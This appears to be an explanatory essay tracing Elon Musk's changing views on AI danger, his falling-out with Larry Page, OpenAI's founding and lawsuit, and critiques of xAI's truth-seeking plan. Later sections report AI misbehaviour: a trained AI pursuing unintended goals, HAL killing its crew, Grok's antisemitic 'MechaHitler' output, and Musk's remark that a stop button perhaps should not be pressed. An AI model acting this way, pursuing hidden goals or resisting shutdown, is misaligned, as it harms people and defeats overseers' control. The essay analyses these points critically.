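Musk and Page met again less than four weeks after the date Tegmark gives for the party. The ethics board that DeepMind's founders had insisted on held its first meeting on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues attribute these details to three people familiar with the meeting. Isaacson, who calls the board a "safety council", lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chair Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman among those present. He says the board never met again and that Musk dismissed it, in ruder terms, as basically worthless.

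The board meeting came too late to be the reason Musk went to Obama, but it could have encouraged him to start OpenAI, because his dinner with Altman took place at about the same time. Metz and colleagues don't make clear whether the dinner or the meeting came first.

This meeting left Hassabis angry with Musk. According to Mallaby, quoted in the LessWrong review, DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board. Musk may have been right that the ethics board had no real power, but DeepMind could hardly have kept sharing its plans with people backing a competitor. Isaacson's account in Time gives Musk's verdict but not Hassabis's.

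### The insult or the recruitment?

Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party, and that Musk later called the insult "the last straw". They must mean at least some weeks after it, since both men were at the August meeting.

Musk gave Isaacson a different reason for the falling-out, which was that he had recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, to OpenAI. Sutskever joined in 2015 as a co-founder and chief scientist, for a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me for personally recruiting Ilya," Musk said in a passage that Thier quotes from the book, adding that Page then refused to spend time with him. Musk says he told Page that nobody would have needed a "countervailing force" if Page had been less cavalier about safety.

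Both explanations can be true if they refer to different people's decisions. The insult gave Musk a reason to set up a rival to Google, and hiring Sutskever for that rival gave Page a reason to cut Musk off. The recruitment better explains the end of the friendship, because Musk told Isaacson, and later the court, that Page broke off contact. Page had made the insult himself, so he had less reason to take offence at it than at losing a top scientist to a friend. However, Musk is the source for both explanations.

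### What Musk said in court

Musk told both stories under oath in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He testified for more than seven hours over three days, starting on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He said that Page and Brin had repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that after Sutskever moved, Page "refused to speak to me ever again". This is close to what Musk had told Isaacson, though more final.

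Musk's account of the quarrel had changed more. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk told him that was insane, and Page called him a speciesist. In Isaacson's book, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, which is less extreme than accepting that they might kill everyone. In Tegmark's account, Page expected a good outcome. Page may have gone further in private, but Musk also had a reason to make Page sound extreme, because Musk wanted the jury to believe that he had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to protect people from Google.

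Press reports of the testimony do not include the exchange about the flicker of light. In Isaacson's book, "pro-human" is Musk's answer to the insult, but in court he said that Page had called him "a speciesist for being pro-human", according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. Courthouse News reported that Musk spoke in a monotone for most of the day and became most animated when he talked about Page.

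It isn't clear that Musk gave a date. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, places the conversation in 2015, but her quotes from Musk don't include a year, so she may have supplied it. Reuters gives no date. Neither report mentions a birthday party, so Musk may have been describing a different argument with Page, or combining several from memory.

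Axios called it an "oft-told story", and Musk had simplified it over the years. In 2023 he traced OpenAI to many late-night talks with Page. In 2026 he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" This version makes the founding sound like a response to one remark and leaves out his failed attempt to keep DeepMind from Google.

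## How did Musk's account of the danger change between the two books?

Musk told Vance over dinner that he worried a kind friend would make a terrible mistake with AI. In the last part of Isaacson's account, which runs to the summer of 2023, Musk worries about several companies, partly for political reasons, and is building AI himself.

| | Vance (2015) | Isaacson (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the danger | Larry Page, a friend who means well | Page and Google, later also Microsoft and OpenAI |
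| How harm comes about | Machines stop obeying, and Page causes a catastrophe by accident | Machines replace people or turn on them; one company controls AI; chatbots spread political bias, disinformation and scams |
| What would prevent it | Musk proposes nothing at the dinner | Regulation, many competing systems, machines tied to human will, and finally truth-seeking AI |
| What Musk does | He worries | He invests, lobbies a president, co-founds OpenAI and then starts xAI |

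Vance's column is short partly because it rests on one conversation, while Isaacson covers eleven years.

### From Neuralink to xAI

Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, develops chips to connect the brain directly to a computer. Isaacson gives Musk's wish to tie AI to human will as one reason for the company. But a faster connection only carries a person's wishes to the machine, without making the machine follow them. If the machine were much more intelligent than the person, it might end up steering them.

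Isaacson attributes Musk's break with OpenAI in 2018 to his determination to develop AI at his own companies. Musk tried to persuade Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla, but the team refused. Altman took over as president and started a for-profit arm, which raised money from Microsoft and others. Musk then built rival AI teams. One worked on Dojo, a supercomputer for training AI on video. Another worked on Optimus, a humanlike robot, though Vance had earlier described Musk dreading a fleet of AI-enhanced robots under Page's control.

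By early 2023 he had new fears. He thought chatbots, especially those of Microsoft and Google, might absorb what he called the "woke-mind virus". He had bought Twitter the previous October, and he also expected people to use chatbots to flood it with disinformation and financial scams. Isaacson points out that humans were already doing this, but that thousands of chatbots could make it a hundred or a thousand times worse.

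These dangers differ in kind from the one Musk described to Vance. They don't require superintelligence, or even disobedience, since a biased chatbot may be doing exactly what its makers trained it to do. Fixing the bias might also leave the problem of control unsolved, because a politically neutral machine could still be impossible to switch off.

In February 2023 Musk summoned Altman to Twitter and told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. Musk demanded to know how a nonprofit funded by donations could legally become a business that might make millions. Altman said the change was legitimate and that he owned no shares. He offered Musk shares, but Musk declined and then began a series of public attacks on the company.

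In March Musk asked Isaacson to come to Austin, to the house of Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive with whom he had twins. They left their phones indoors, in case someone used them to listen, and sat by the pool with the children. Musk argued that human intelligence was levelling off because people were having too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially. Machines could also teach themselves and improve their own code, he said, so they might race ahead of people "sooner than we expected".

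Musk concluded that getting to Mars had become "far more pressing" and that he needed to make AI safe. "That's why I'm starting an AI company," he said. But Hassabis had told him in 2012 that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars, so going there might not protect them. Starting an AI company also seems inconsistent with an open letter Musk signed the same month, which called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months.

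In April Musk told the xAI team to build an assistant for writing computer code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's, and eventually an AGI that would reason and pursue truth. For training, he could supply more than a trillion tweets and 160 billion frames of video a day from Tesla's cars. In July he temporarily limited how many tweets a person could read, to stop Google and Microsoft from copying tweets for their own systems.

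### Would a truth-seeking AI protect people?

Musk told Isaacson that "a maximum truth-seeking AI" would probably want to preserve humanity "because we are an interesting part of the universe". He said more in a public discussion that July, which Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes. He didn't want to program morality into a machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality. He also feared that a machine trained to be good could flip and become the reverse. With the last step supplied, his argument goes like this:

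1. Engineers can build an AI that wants, above all, to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI will want to keep whatever is interesting, because it can learn from it.
3. Humanity is far more interesting than empty planets.
4. The AI will therefore want to preserve humanity.
5. People are safe with a machine that wants to preserve humanity. (Musk leaves this unstated.)

Musk offered this as "the best thing I can come up with" for safety. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. A machine could preserve humanity by keeping a few thousand people in an enclosure. It would not need to keep any particular person alive, or let anyone decide how to live.

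In the same post, Scott Alexander illustrates the point with fruit flies, which many scientists are curious about and usually harm. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and study simulations, which would take fewer resources. It could also lose interest, as scientists did when they built colonies of contented rats, learned what they wanted to know and went back to crueller experiments. And a machine might not find the same things interesting as people do, since random noise is more complex than human beings by some mathematical definitions.

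Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such a machine. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing the rest, but many different goals can produce the behaviour they reward. An AI that explores Neptune's moons might seem admirably curious when its goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because then there would be no atoms left to locate.

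Alexander acknowledges that every laboratory has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. If Musk built a machine to follow orders and told it to be curious, he could still order it to stop when it began dissecting people. If he built it to be curious above all, he would permanently lose that control. Musk's worry about goals flipping also applies to curiosity, since a curious machine could flip into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

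A post on the forum LessWrong, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, observes that people mostly want the truth because it helps them make useful predictions. An AI with almost any goal would want the truth for the same reason, so an AI that seeks truth could still be pursuing nearly anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, reject the plan on similar grounds. They expect that a machine that valued truth above all would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient means of producing truths. According to their online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could back up. Musk complained that it had been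 "too eager to please and be manipulated". The episode is good evidence that xAI could not reliably give a chatbot the character it wanted. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since the supplement argues that an AI's early behaviour has little bearing on what it will pursue later.

Musk does not appear to have answered Alexander directly, but he was still defending truth-seeking in October 2026, on Isaacson's new podcast, *The Builders*. In an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he cites HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it kills them to follow both orders. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. This is sensible advice, but an honest and consistent machine could still be indifferent to what happens to people.

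He also compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people mostly leave alone. The comparison helps his critics more than it helps him, because people find chimpanzees fascinating but have still experimented on them and cleared so much of their forest that the species is endangered.

Musk came closer to filling the gap on 1 December 2026, in an interview with the magazine Tablet. According to a second edited translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he wants people to instil values such as freedom of thought and speech in AI. He praised a proposal he had heard years earlier at a safety conference in Puerto Rico, to give AI the goal of maximising humanity's total freedom of action. This goal at least includes freedom, which curiosity left out. But it is still a morality, and Musk conceded that much of the world doesn't share these values, so his 2023 question about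 whose morality to choose applies here too. Engineers would also still have to get the goal into the machine.

### Did Musk change, or did the reporting?

Musk's idea of how an accident would happen changed less than the books suggest. At MIT in 2014, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and its builders to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The man is overconfident but not malicious, which is very like how Musk describes Page in Vance's dinner scene.

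Musk's later examples were more precise. Fortune (2016) reported that in a Werner Herzog documentary he imagined a fund telling its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might bet against consumer stocks, buy defence stocks "and start a war". In Dowd's 2017 article he described a self-improving strawberry-picking machine that ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In both examples, the machine does harm by following a badly chosen instruction from its owner. The robots in Vance's book may have been a vivid version of the same worry.

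Musk's fear of one company controlling AI also predated 2023. Around the end of 2013, he told Hassabis that Page should not control AI, and Vance could easily have missed that conversation.

His opinion of Page did change. Musk told Vance that Page was a good man who was too trusting, but in 2026 he told Tablet that Page had been in charge of most of the world's AI talent and did not seem to care whether humans survived. The quarrel in Napa, which Musk retold in the same interview, would explain the change if it happened in July 2015, after Vance's book came out. If it happened in 2013, as Isaacson writes, it is harder to explain why Musk still spoke so kindly of Page to Vance.

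Musk's remedies changed most. One of them was openness, and emails from OpenAI's early years show that he privately accepted a limit on it within weeks of the launch. In January 2016, after someone had sent Musk Alexander's essay against openness in AI, Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. Sutskever added that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup."

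Musk's concern about political bias in AI was new. It does not appear in the warnings he gave between 2014 and 2017, when no chatbot could hold much of a conversation about politics and he did not own a social network.

### Safety or control?

Altman had good reason to belittle Musk but accepted that his concern about AI was sincere. After Musk attacked OpenAI in 2023, Altman called him a jerk in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, but added, "I think he does really care." Musk had also been warning about AI for years before he had a chatbot business.

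Isaacson also reports a less flattering motive. Musk resented having founded and funded OpenAI only to be left out when AI took off. Altman went further in May 2026, testifying that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit. The emails are better evidence because they predate it by years. In September 2017, during the founders' negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. Sutskever added that Musk feared Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad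 idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he wrote that Tesla was the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google".

The emails support Altman's claims about the stake and the merger, but Axios cites only Altman for the claim about the children. The emails also weaken Musk's complaint that OpenAI betrayed its mission by seeking profit, because he had been willing to discuss a for-profit company when he expected to run it.

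Musk took a stricter line at the trial. Axios reports that he told the court humanity could prevent AI from "killing us all" only by denying it to people who hoped to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He did not have to elaborate, because SpaceX had recently acquired xAI and was in the quiet period before selling shares to the public. If his argument is right, his own company is part of the danger. Even if OpenAI's change of course left him no choice but to compete, that gives no reason to think xAI is safer.

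Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, did not address the dangers of AI but suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. That suggestion is only partly fair. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that in October 2024 Musk was still telling people that AI might go "bad" while he raised billions for xAI.

KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) reports that Altman won the case in May 2026. Musk reportedly lost because he brought his claims too late. If so, the verdict did not settle why he brought them. Sincere fear and a wish for control can easily go together, because someone who believes that the wrong owner could end the human race has a strong reason to want to be the owner. Musk warned that Page's good intentions were no protection, but he seems not to have applied that warning to himself.

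### What Musk said in 2026

Musk now expects humans to lose control of AI, though he once accused Page of taking that control for granted. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought humans were unlikely to still be in charge in ten years, just as chimpanzees are not in charge now. He said the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance".

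The interviewer asked Musk twice about his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots would wipe out humanity. Musk said that the risk was "not zero" and then talked about the eventual death of the universe. He neither repeated nor withdrew the estimate, although according to the transcript site's summary he kept it.

Musk has also changed his mind about stopping AI development. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could. His view had begun to change by July 2025, when he said at the launch of Grok 4 that if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). By 2026 he thought that even if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it".

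Musk admitted to The Economist that he had helped cause the AI race. He had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI staff had then founded Anthropic, which he considered the leader in AI. He said these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", and that one could be sad about it or "join the club". Hassabis had objected to a rival laboratory from the start, and Musk now largely agrees with him about the result.

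Musk has moved away from relying on government to oversee AI. In 2014 he leaned towards government regulation, and by his own account he asked Obama for it the next year. In July 2026 he wanted leading companies to give competitors a week or two to examine new models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that others had found. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But they may share an interest in releasing models quickly, and the plan does little about a danger that all of them miss. Six large companies already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which xAI has not joined.

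Musk told The Economist that he would set aside his differences with Altman for this, "for the good of the world". By October he was less willing, and said on Isaacson's podcast, in 虎嗅网's translation, that it would be hard to include OpenAI because Altman had lost his trust. He was friendlier to Anthropic, and had supplied it with computing power after meeting its team to judge their characters. That is some evidence that rivalry was not his only motive, though he was presumably also selling a service.

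Isaacson told Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, that he started the podcast to press AI's builders on its dangers. According to Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026), Musk answered that AI might threaten humanity's existence but that he could not stop it. He could watch or take part, and taking part was more interesting and might let him steer AI in a safer direction. Other builders apparently feel the same, and EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) describes them as trapped in a race that none of them can pause. Each may be unable to pause it alone, but Musk no longer seems sure that he wants a joint pause, though he has more means than almost anyone to press for one.

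观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reports that in the Tablet interview that December, Musk again said the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity was "not zero". He hopes for a future like the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where vastly superior machines look after people and help them flourish. People in those books are safe because the machines are kind, which is close to the happy outcome Page predicted in Napa.
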